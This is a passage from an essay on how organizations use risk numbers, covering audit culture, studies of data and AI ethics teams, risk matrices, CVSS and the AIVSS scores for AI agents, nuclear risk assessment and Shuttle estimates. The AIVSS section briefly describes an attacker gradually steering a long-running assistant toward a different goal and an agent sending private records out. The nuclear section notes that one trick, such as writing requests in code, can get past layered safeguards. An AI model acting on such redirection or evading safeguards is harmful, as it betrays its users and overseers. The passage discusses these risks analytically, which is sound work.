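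Porter's engineers needed numbers to get a decision accepted, but people also want a record to point to if the decision goes wrong. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that auditors, insurers and governments, whose job is to handle primary risks for everyone else, increasingly concentrate on the secondary risks to themselves.

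Suppose a safety tester has doubts about a model that solved 55 tasks against a cut-off of 60. Writing "below the threshold" is safer for the tester than writing "I think it's fine", whichever would be more useful to colleagues. If something terrible happens, the tester who cited the threshold can show that they followed the procedure, while the one who gave an opinion is on record as having been wrong. The workers in Colorado who feared being overruled by a supervisor had a similar worry.

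Power's evidence for a broad shift is fairly thin, and includes what he calls an impressionistic look through twenty years of accountancy magazines. He also accepts that guarding its reputation can be rational for a single firm, and that the two kinds of risk may be hard to separate where reputation is most of what a firm owns. Fear of blame can also reduce primary risk if it makes a company run a test it would otherwise have skipped. Staff are less passive in Power's *Artefacts of risk management*, a shortened version of a 2016 essay. They sometimes resist and sometimes give in to a "logic of auditability", the pressure to work in ways an auditor can check.

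Calculations don't always protect those who rely on them, as one of Power's examples shows. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure, at sea. According to calculations, this was the least environmentally harmful option, but Shell had failed to get that across to the public and campaigners. Drivers boycotted its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money.

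Shell lacked legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when people accept it as properly made, even if they disagree with it. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal procedures to gain legitimacy, while the daily work carries on much as before. Sociologists call this gap between procedure and practice "decoupling". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of school principals who introduce a formal plan to improve teaching but seldom visit classrooms to check whether teachers follow it.

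Decoupling can mean that a company promises to run a safety test and then doesn't, or that it runs the test every time although the test has little to do with the danger. Ali and colleagues draw on later work by Bromley and Powell, who expect faithful but ineffective procedures to become more common as the public demands transparency, because breaking a published promise now looks like a moral failure. Bromley and Powell also expect such procedures where results are hard to measure, which is true of catastrophic AI risk. Outside auditors who check only whether a company followed its own rules would notice if it skipped a test, but not if the test was useless.

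### Inside data and AI teams

Porter and Power mostly describe professions and public bodies. Researchers who spent time with data teams also found experts in a weak position there, but those experts didn't always adopt stricter methods as a result.

*Legitimating Illegitimate Practices* (Stice-Lusvardi, Hinds and Valentine, 2024) reports a 20-month ethnography of data analysts at a financial technology company. The analysts needed other teams' cooperation to do their work and to show its value. Those teams often wanted analysis that the analysts considered illegitimate, including badly designed experiments and "peeking", which means looking at an experiment's results before it has finished. Peeking is a problem because chance can make a result look significant temporarily. Checking ten times at the usual 5% significance threshold, and stopping as soon as a result looks significant, raises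 the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist from 5% to about 19%.

The analysts sometimes resisted, but more often they complied. They openly lowered their stated standards, then promoted the looser methods through standard procedures, software platforms and advocacy within the company.

This fits Porter's view that weak experts can't insist on their own judgement. But the analysts' methods became looser because they served colleagues who wanted answers, while the Corps's methods became stricter because its enemies were looking for mistakes. An AI safety team may face both pressures, from critics outside the company and from product teams inside it. How carefully it produces its numbers may depend on which group's cooperation it needs more.

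Passi and Jackson's *Trust in Data Science* (2018) is a study of a large American e-commerce and media company, based on more than 50 interviews and the six months Passi worked there as a data scientist in 2017. In one project, the team tried to predict which customers would cancel a service. Only about 30% of the customers flagged by the better of its two models cancelled. A business analyst had expected 80% or 90% and was badly disappointed. The data scientists were also disappointed at first, but the result later bothered them less, although the score hadn't improved. They argued that the problem was very hard and replaced the yes-or-no predictions with a list of customers ranked by risk, which drew attention away from the 30%.

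That could be rationalization, but it could also be good sense. If, say, 5% of all customers cancel, a list on which 30% cancel is six times better than picking names at random. Whether 30% is a bad score depends on what the company would do without the model.

The business analysts called the results useful within minutes. They liked a list of the factors with the most influence on the model's output, because it matched what they already believed. The accuracy score, which came up once in the hour-long meeting, was not why they found the results useful. They agreed to a pilot test.

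Another team at the company wanted to predict which car buyers with poor credit would get a loan. Business staff treated a credit score of 500 as the cut-off, but much of the data gave scores only as ranges, and many applicants were in the range from 476 to 525. The data scientist couldn't tell which side of the cut-off they were on, so he deleted them. After that, 76% of the applicants his model placed above 500 were actually above it. He admitted the solution was imperfect. It left out the people closest to the cut-off, who are the hardest to classify and for whom a prediction would be most useful. The business team turned down even a pilot test, mainly because nobody could explain how the model reached its decisions.

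The model that scored 30% got a trial, while the one that scored 76% didn't. This suggests that something other than a high score persuaded people, though the scores measure different tasks and so don't show that anyone chose the worse model. Passi and Jackson also noticed that staff scrutinized numbers that seemed too low and tended to accept good ones without question. The child welfare workers in Colorado treated unwelcome scores in much the same way.

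The study by Ali and colleagues comes closest to AI safety. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, after contacting more than 150. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may not be typical. The ethics staff generally found their colleagues friendly but had little authority to delay a product, and their companies rewarded whatever raised revenue or the number of users.

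Several of them were therefore trying to turn ethics into a metric. One said it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had made fairness one of the company's main targets. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged was assigned to show that leaving its product's speed unchanged would lose more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before.

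Outsiders expect the company to prove itself, but inside the company, the employee asking for a delay was the one who needed a number. Colleagues who wanted to launch could rely on targets that everyone already accepted. A risk threshold could help such an employee a great deal if somebody has managed to measure the danger, because it puts some of the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

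People who don't believe in numbers can also use them as a tactic. *A number is worth more than a thousand pictures* describes designers who embraced quantification cynically, as a form of resistance.

Government agencies face doubts about their judgement from outside. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *Legitimacy practices, algorithms, and the new bureaucratic quantification*, examine more than 50 years of reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. They argue that agencies defend their independence through routine practices, and that adopting algorithms has changed what the state accepts as legitimate authority in an agency. If they are right, using numbers to meet a demand for proof can also change what people later accept as proof, so that an official with good reasons but no algorithm looks less credible than before. However, audit reports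 are better evidence of what auditors expect than of how officials decide.

None of these studies followed a team that tests AI models for catastrophic risks. Such a team may have more power than the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, particularly if company rules require the team's review before a release. The pressures look similar, but fieldwork in a safety team is needed to find out how strong they are there.

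### Trusted experts and close colleagues

One objection to Porter is that strong experts quantify too. Physicists rely on measurement, and few people would call physics a weak profession. Late in the nineteenth century, elite scientists argued fiercely over the standard unit of electrical resistance. They wanted a common unit so that scientists everywhere could use one another's results, which is a good reason to have a strict standard even when people trust each other.

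Porter argues that secure experts usually keep the right to change their methods. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, thought of calculation as a professional art and wanted to train a statistical elite. He also taught that scientists should keep their personal biases out of their judgements. American social scientists, who badly needed credibility, took up that part of his teaching and came to treat statistics as something close to a mechanical procedure, which gave them less freedom in using much the same mathematics.

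This answer saves Porter's theory by narrowing it. An AI company's use of numbers is only weak evidence of whether anyone distrusts it, and whether its staff may depart from those numbers is better evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may depart from them, so in this respect the company is closer to the British actuaries than to the American accountants. The theory predicts that OpenAI will lose some of that freedom as outside auditors and legal reporting duties become more common. If companies tightened their rules mainly after their tests improved, with little pressure from outside, that would count against the theory.

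The theory is harder to apply to colleagues in one team, who are not distant strangers and have less use for a score when they know whom to trust. Porter himself thinks that informal understanding works best in close-knit groups, and that formal rules substitute for it where "everybody is, in a way, an outsider". Passi and Jackson's fieldwork supports this. Business teams trusted results that came from senior analysts, and data scientists trusted a dataset more if it came from a business analyst than from a data engineer.

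But the people in a large company do not all know and trust each other. Ali and colleagues describe constant reorganizations that broke up working relationships, and the intern had three bosses in three months. Colleagues who know each other well can also distrust each other's incentives, for instance if one will be promoted for launching on time. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation fought for years even though they worked for the same government.

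Colleagues may also want a threshold for reasons other than distrust. When someone Ali and colleagues interviewed recommended software for checking whether a model treats different groups fairly, engineers asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" They seem, reasonably, to have wanted to know when their work would be finished. Often there was no good answer. If somebody says 80% just to be helpful, the engineers can continue working, but people who later see the figure in a report may assume there was evidence for it.

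## Putting unlike harms on one scale

The engineers who asked whether the fairness threshold was 80% or 85% already had a scale, but safety reviewers often have to make one, because deaths, stolen data and lost money are measured in different units. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as the comparison of different things by a common measure. People compare bread and haircuts by price, and they can compare terrorist attacks and faulty traffic lights by expected deaths per year.

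Large organizations could hardly make choices without putting unlike harms on one scale. A health service that can afford a vaccine or a scanner, but not both, will favour one group of patients over another whichever it buys. If its staff estimate how many years of life each would save, other people can at least see the trade-off and argue with it.

But a common measure keeps only one fact about each harm. The hypothetical attack and traffic-light fault described earlier both come to 0.5 expected deaths a year. That figure doesn't show that the attack is deliberate, or that 5,000 deaths at once could overwhelm a city in a way that five would not. It also doesn't show how reliable each probability is. Engineers can count past traffic-light faults, while the chance of the attack is mostly guesswork.

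A common measure also needs an exchange rate between different harms, and people sometimes set one without noticing. OpenAI's definition of severe harm puts thousands of deaths in the same category as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the rules that follow treat the two alike. This implies a rough price for a life, though presumably nobody at OpenAI set out to choose one.

Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a form of power and discuss what is at stake when people call something incommensurable, meaning that no common measure can do it justice. In the 1970s the Yavapai of Fort McDowell, Arizona, refused to sell land for a dam that would have flooded much of their reservation. They objected to putting a price on the land, as most parents would object to putting a price on their child, so a higher offer would not have helped.

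Refusing to compare outcomes also causes problems. Some people think human extinction would be so bad that no benefit could justify any chance of it. Taken literally, this view rules out every AI model with any chance of causing extinction, including one that might prevent extinction from another cause. Anyone who holds the view would then have to compare the risk that model adds with the risk it removes.

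### How a matrix can rank the smaller risk higher

A risk matrix lets people rate unlike harms on one scale without exact probabilities. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found organizations using matrices to assess risks related to terrorism, road building, office safety and climate change. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a matrix as one format for a company's risk estimates.

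A risk matrix might measure probability and severity from 0 to 1, each in five equal bins numbered 1 (0 to 0.2) to 5 (0.8 to 1). Multiplying the two bin numbers gives a score between 1 and 25.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Bins | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.79 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0.31 |

A team that works down the list by score will deal with A first, although B's expected loss is nearly twice as large. This happens because both of A's figures are just above the bottom of their bins, while both of B's are just below the top of theirs.

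Smaller bins would make the matrix's ranking mistakes smaller but would not remove them. The 3 × 3 cell covers expected losses from 0.16 to 0.36, and the 2 × 4 cell covers losses from 0.12 to 0.32. Because these ranges overlap, the matrix will put some pairs of hazards in the wrong order. The ranges of any two cells that share a side also overlap, however small the cells are, so a matrix that ranks those cells differently must get some pairs wrong.

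A matrix can also give very different hazards the same score, which Cox calls range compression. A hazard with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.61 scores 1 × 4 = 4. A hazard with 0.39 for both also scores 4 (2 × 2), but its expected loss is about 25 times as large.

Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The five-by-five grid does better if people use its scores, which guarantee the right order for about 54% of pairs when hazards are spread evenly over the grid. But many organizations colour the cells and look only at the colours. If scores up to 4 are green, scores of 15 or more are red and the rest are yellow, the only comparison certain to be right is between a red hazard and a green one, and only about 15% of pairs are of that kind. These percentages understate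 a little how well matrices perform, because a matrix may also put many of the other pairs in the right order, though it can't guarantee it.

Matrices do worst when severe hazards are less likely than mild ones. The blog Eight to Late, in its account of Cox's argument, explains that ranking the hazards at random can then be better than using the matrix. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides probability and severity into low and high at 0.5, and every hazard's two figures add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 counts as medium because one figure is high, and its expected loss is 0.09. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 counts as low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix gets all comparisons between the two groups wrong, while a coin toss would get about half right.

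I made the numbers line up for the example, but severe hazards usually are rarer than mild ones.

Kitchen fires happen every day, but fires that destroy a city almost never do. Similarly, chatbots constantly give wrong answers, but an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands would be rare. A risk matrix can do worse than a coin flip on such hazards, depending on where they fall on the grid, so a company can't assume its matrix is better than nothing.

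Cox also objects that raters can judge severity differently and that a matrix's colours are a poor guide to spending. Suppose a software fault will probably have no effect but might shut down a hospital. One rater may enter the average outcome as its severity and another the worst case, so they could give the same risk opposite ratings. As for spending, a red risk may be very expensive to reduce even slightly, while a software update might remove a yellow one entirely.

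National and international standards encouraged organizations to adopt risk matrices, yet Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. Ziosi and colleagues raise the fair concern that safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't match established risk management, but the history of the matrix suggests that an established method may have little evidence behind it.

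### What people get from a matrix anyway

Defenders can reply that a matrix is meant to get people from different departments to rate how likely and how bad each hazard on the same list is, and that nobody should treat it as a calculation. The public health researchers Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu take Cox's criticism seriously but agree that a matrix can promote discussion that separates high risks from low ones.

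Suppose two reviewers both call a model "risky", but one expects it to leak customers' addresses fairly often and the other thinks there is a tiny chance that it will help someone make a weapon. When they have to place the risk on a grid, they discover that they are worried about different things and want different safeguards.

This argument supports the grid but does little to justify the score, because multiplying the bins discards the distinction that the discussion brought out. A team could keep each hazard's position on the grid, and the reasons for it, without multiplying the bins. It would then need another way to decide which hazard to deal with first, which may be why people want the score.

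Jordan, Mitterhofer and Jørgensen (2018), in *The interdiscursive appeal of risk matrices*, offer another explanation of why matrices are popular. They argue that users respond to associations and analogies that go "far beyond concerns with precise measurement", and that a matrix makes complex and poorly understood processes look simple and manageable. If they are right, an orange cell may calm people in a meeting partly because it makes the problem look under control. Their evidence concerns the symbolism of matrices and how people promote them in different fields, so it can't show whether the people who use them make worse decisions. *Performing risk and the project*, a 2013 article about companies working together in the Norwegian oil industry, describes risk maps as "mediating instruments", which is closer to the defenders' view.

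Some disputes over risks are settled before anyone assigns a score. *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies* follows a very large project over a long period. The risk framework, its visual tools and the consultants' work determined which uncertainties counted as risks. The article calls the accepted ones "pure risks" and those excluded after a disagreement "impure risks". The finished matrix does not show the excluded ones. OpenAI's rule that a Tracked Category must be measurable could similarly exclude some risks before they are scored.

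People also commonly use matrices to justify a proposal or demonstrate that a safety measure has worked, according to *Risk matrices*, a paper on workplace safety. A manager who has just paid for a safety measure would naturally want the risk to move to a better cell.

Experiments only partly support the defenders. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix was not always better than plain text for presenting risks. On many matrices, each step up the scale is a multiple of the last, such as ten times as many deaths. People understood these matrices better when the labels also grew by multiplication.

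Colour can mislead. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, a group at Cambridge University that studied how to communicate evidence, reports that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias, and they are also the most likely to use a matrix. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

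On the five-by-five grid, this preference could lead a team to pass up a much larger reduction in expected loss. Suppose the team can make only one of two improvements. The first lowers hazard A's probability from 0.41 to 0.39, which cuts its expected loss by less than 0.01 but reduces its score from 9 to 6. The second lowers both the probability and the severity of a larger hazard from 0.59 to 0.41. This cuts the expected loss by 0.18, about twenty times as much, but the score stays at 9, so a team that wants its chart to look better will choose the first.

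### Scores for software flaws

Security teams make a similar judgement every day, because they learn of more software flaws than they can fix at once. Many rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains the system. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether different users give the same flaw the same score, and whether each user scores it the same way again later, in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*.

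A rater answers eight questions about a flaw:

- Four cover how hard an attack would be: whether the attacker can strike from a distance, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires and whether a user has to do something first.
- One, called Scope, asks whether the damage can spread beyond the part of the system responsible for the flaw.
- Three ask how badly an attack would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means whether secrets leak, whether data get altered and whether the system keeps running.

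Each answer has a numerical weight. For a flaw whose damage doesn't spread, version 3.1 of the system combines the weights like this:

Score = 8.22 × (distance × complexity × access × user action) + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality)(1 − integrity)(1 − availability)]

The result is rounded up to one decimal place and can't exceed 10. Scores from 4.0 are Medium, from 7.0 High and from 9.0 Critical. For example, an old flaw in Adobe Acrobat let an attacker take over a computer with a malicious PDF file. The first part of the formula gives about 1.83 and the second about 5.87, so the flaw scores 7.8, or High.

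Wunder and colleagues quote a 2018 critique from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, in which Spring and others complained that the formula, with its constants 8.22 and 6.42, was not "empirically or theoretically justified". FIRST used a list of 100 flaws when it developed the formula, but that doesn't establish that flaws scoring 8 do more damage than flaws scoring 7, or that the difference between 7 and 8 means the same as the difference between 3 and 4.

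The score also leaves out much of what matters about a flaw. Spring and others later objected that it ignores consequences for human life. A flaw in an insulin pump gets the same base score as one in an office printer if the eight answers are the same. FIRST warns against using CVSS, which measures severity, to measure risk, but 56% of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed used it in assessing risk.

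Their main survey had 196 participants, who had been using CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each rated four flaws. About 60% said an attack on Acrobat had to come from the victim's own machine, which matches the official answer, and about 40% said it could come over a network. With the other answers unchanged, the second choice raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8. Both scores are High, so this disagreement would matter only to someone who ranks flaws by their exact score.

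Raters agreed much less about scope, meaning whether the damage would stay contained or spread. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For each of the five flaws on which the researchers compared these answers, about 60% of raters said the damage would stay contained and about 40% said it would spread. Agreement was below 0.1 for every flaw, on a scale where 1 means full agreement.

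Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Differences in information or values may lead colleagues to disagree, but they don't explain why so many people changed their own ratings of the same short description.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. The researchers chose flaws and questions that experts had described as troublesome. Participants also rated the flaws alone, whereas in their jobs an average of ten people take part in an assessment, and colleagues often review the score. More years of experience with CVSS did not lead to more correct answers, but consulting the official documents while scoring did. About 30% of participants had never read them. Clearer definitions might therefore help more than extra experience would.

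In the survey, 85% of respondents thought CVSS was inconsistent, and 80% still found it useful. One participant called it a "veneer of objectivity used to justify whatever subjective opinion the scorer brings", but also compared it to democracy, the worst system except for all the others. Another wanted a low score for a minor weakness and got it by arbitrarily entering in the calculator that an attacker would need physical access to the machine.

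That low score may have been sensible, but a customer who sees only the number will think the rater reached it by following the rules, when the rater chose the score first and then found inputs to produce it. Porter's mechanical objectivity depends on rules that constrain the expert's judgment, and here the rules constrained only how that judgment was presented.

Users often valued something other than the number. Several liked being able to explain to customers how severe a flaw was. One said, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring," which is very close to the best defence of the risk matrix.

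### Scores for AI agents

An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email or a database, can make an ordinary software flaw more dangerous. If an attacker tricks a reporting program into reading private records, the damage may stop there, but an agent might also send those records to a competitor. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to take account of this. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, and the security company Spektion still described it as early-stage in mid-2026. AIVSS rates security flaws in particular agents, a narrower task than deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

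A rater starts with the flaw's CVSS score and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These include how freely it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can modify itself. The total determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the formula adds:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

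The threat multiplier is normally 0.97 and falls to 0.5 if there is no known way to exploit the flaw. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually talks a long-running assistant into pursuing a different goal, which makes the assistant give inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1, or Low. The agent's factors add up to 6.5, which raises the final score to 7.1, or High.

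This system has most of the problems of the older ones, starting with range compression. The CVSS scores in OWASP's ten worked examples run from 2.1 to 9.4, but the final scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. OWASP may have chosen especially dangerous examples, but a company whose agents all scored this way would get little help in deciding what to fix first.

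Raters could also easily disagree. OWASP gives the assistant in the example the full 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goal. But the scoring guide reserves a 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write or run code, and gives 0.5 to those that can change only their own instructions or settings. A second rater could reasonably choose 0.5, which would make the final score 6.7 and the flaw Medium instead of High.

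The safeguard rating matters even more. A "strong" rating multiplies the score by 0.67, and the score before mitigation can't exceed 10, so no agent with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, which is Medium. In one of the examples, an agent that wrongly shuts off a city's water supply scores 9.2 with weak safeguards, 7.6 with partial ones and 6.1 with strong ones. Good safeguards should lower the score, but if the multiplier for strong safeguards were 0.70, the worst flaws could still reach High. OWASP calls 0.67 a "provisional anchor" set by consensus among the designers, and plans to adjust it when organizations report how well their safeguards work.

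The document warns that the difference between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10, and tells users not to average scores. But its formula adds up ten ratings with equal weight, so the step from no memory to some memory counts as much as the step from no autonomy to some autonomy. The document also tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are Critical. Under this guidance, users should act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from Medium to High, but ignore the larger difference between 7.2 and 8.8. People in the Winton Centre's studies paid too much attention to boundaries of this kind.

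AIVSS avoids one known weakness by requiring version 4.0 of CVSS, which replaced the confusing Scope question with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. Wunder and colleagues studied version 3.1, so their figures don't show how consistently people would rate flaws with the new questions. Repeating their study with AIVSS would take fairly little work and would be worth doing before companies rely on the scores to approve releases.

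OWASP already proposes using the scores in those approvals. A committee would combine them with its own judgement to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. The class would determine how much testing the agent needs and whether a more senior group has to approve it. The committee could therefore overrule a clearly wrong score, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can, but an agent wrongly classed as Low might never get the tests that would reveal the mistake.

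The group is also working on a companion to the scores that uses SSVC, a decision-tree method that Spring and other critics of CVSS developed. OWASP intends teams to use the trees alongside the scores, to turn a severity band into a decision about what to do. A team answers a few questions in order, and the answers lead directly to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. The people who design the tree still have to decide which combinations of harms deserve the same response. But a colleague who disagrees with the result can point to the answer or branch that seems wrong, which is much harder to do with a score of 7.1.

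## How accurate risk numbers have been in safety engineering

Nuclear engineers use trees of questions to calculate how often a reactor will have a serious accident, a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They have better information than AI companies do, because they know what a reactor's parts are, how they connect and how often most of them break. PRA should therefore be a good test of whether anyone can produce accurate numbers for rare disasters.

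Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, explain PRA through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which uses PRA to plan inspections, judge incidents and review changes to power plants.

### From a broken pipe to a melted core

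A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if it loses its cooling water. With invented figures, an engineer could estimate the chance of this in three steps:

1. A cooling pipe breaks. Records of similar pipes suggest that this happens once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).
2. The emergency cooling fails. It has two pumps, either of which would be enough, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. Both fail 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). The power supply they share also fails 1 time in 10,000, so the total is about 2 in 10,000.
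3. The operators don't connect a backup water supply in time. They fail to do this 1 time in 10.

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.00000002, or one melted core in 50 million reactor-years.

The sequence from the broken pipe to the melted core is one path through an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches on whether each safety system works. The second step uses a fault tree, which starts with one system's failure and works backwards to the broken parts that could cause it. Engineers multiply the parts' failure probabilities where several must all fail and add them where any one failure is enough. A real assessment covers thousands of paths and adds up their probabilities.

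The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the same technician services both pumps and, 1 time in 1,000, makes a mistake that disables both. The cooling then fails 12 times in 10,000, and the estimate rises sixfold to about one melted core in 8 million reactor-years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It's easy to leave out because the records of single pumps wouldn't show it.

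*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives two examples of nuclear risk calculations that treat failures as independent. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. It assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years, and multiplied the three probabilities (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). The second example is the Fukushima plant in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

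AI companies that protect a model with several layers of safeguards face the same problem. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would give the wrong answer if one trick, such as writing requests in code, gets past all of them.

### What would show the total to be right

Checking an estimate such as one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years takes a very long time. By the rule of thumb used earlier for AI releases (three divided by the number of trials), showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melted core. The world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2012.

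Engineers therefore look for indirect evidence, starting with the individual parts of a risk assessment. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates in reactor assessments generally agree with operating records. The NRC compared estimates for five kinds of safety system with such records. Four generally agreed, and the fifth had too little data. Early experts overestimated how often the events that can start an accident would occur.

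This is good evidence for the numbers at the bottom of the trees, but a total can still be wrong if a branch is missing. Analysts at first concentrated on reactors running at full power. A French team then found that under some conditions core damage could be about as likely at low power or during shutdown as at full power, an omission that more data on pumps would not have corrected.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

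The first comprehensive assessment of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. It took 60 people, three years and about $4 million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government adviser who met Rasmussen in 1972 found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000). American reactors of the relevant types had by then run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no core melt. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without an event, that record was consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

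The summary for the public compared nuclear accidents with other disasters. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteor would do so by hitting an American population centre. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident; the team estimated later cancers separately.

Some members of Congress had misgivings, and the NRC asked seven experts with differing views on nuclear safety to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and said the NRC should use it more. But they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and were certain that the error ranges were "greatly understated".

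The reviewers found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had too little data in many places and probably underestimated common-cause failures. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. But the team also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done in a serious fire in 1975. Nobody knew how to weigh these errors against each other. Lewis agreed on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

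The nuclear industry's own researchers were more confident in the 1975 figures. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the figures probably overstated the risk, and at worst understated it by less than a factor of four.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. Its chairman sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). NRC staff could still use the figures to compare designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account.

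### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

Raju counts eight commercial reactors that suffered significant melting of fuel between 1969 and 2011, including three at Fukushima. That is one for every 1,900 reactor-years. The French company Areva estimated that its newest design, the EPR, would suffer core damage about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. If every reactor in the world had been that safe, the expected number of such accidents by the end of 2012 would have been about 0.01.

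Raju concludes that the accident record nearly rules out the industry's figures, even if safety has improved a great deal over time. The argument is a convincing reason to distrust such small numbers, but it's a weaker test of the EPR itself, because none of the eight reactors was an EPR and a new design could be far safer than old ones.

The 1975 estimate is fairer to check because it was about reactors that existed. Three of the eight accidents, at Chernobyl and at two French gas-cooled reactors, involved types that Rasmussen's team didn't study. The other five come to about one accident in 3,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident, though the reactor-years still include those of other reactor types. The accident rate therefore looks about four to seven times as high as the team's central estimate, which puts it near the edge of their stated range. That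 is a respectable result for an event that had not yet happened at any reactor of the kind in question, though it compares American predictions with accidents that mostly happened elsewhere.

Siu and colleagues reject comparisons between the accident record and risk assessments as a basis for regulation. Published estimates from the accident record range from about one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500, depending on which reactors and accidents the analyst includes. All of them treat the reactors in a group as interchangeable, although assessed risk differs more than tenfold between American plants alone. Owners have also changed their plants after accidents and earlier assessments. These are good objections, although the NRC has an obvious interest in defending its own method. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should make analysts re-examine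 their models.

Near misses are much more common than core melts, so they provide more data for estimating how often core damage occurs. In a near miss, a plant might lose its main cooling and one backup but keep the second. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) use such events to estimate the frequency of core damage in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They consider PRA weakest at estimating the overall level of risk and recommend combining it with near-miss statistics.

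### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew often enough, and was dangerous enough, for its record to show which of two estimates of its risk was better. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Challenger and its crew of seven. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

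NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and ended the programme in 2011. The Shuttles had flown 135 times with two losses, or about 1 in 68. If the risk of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

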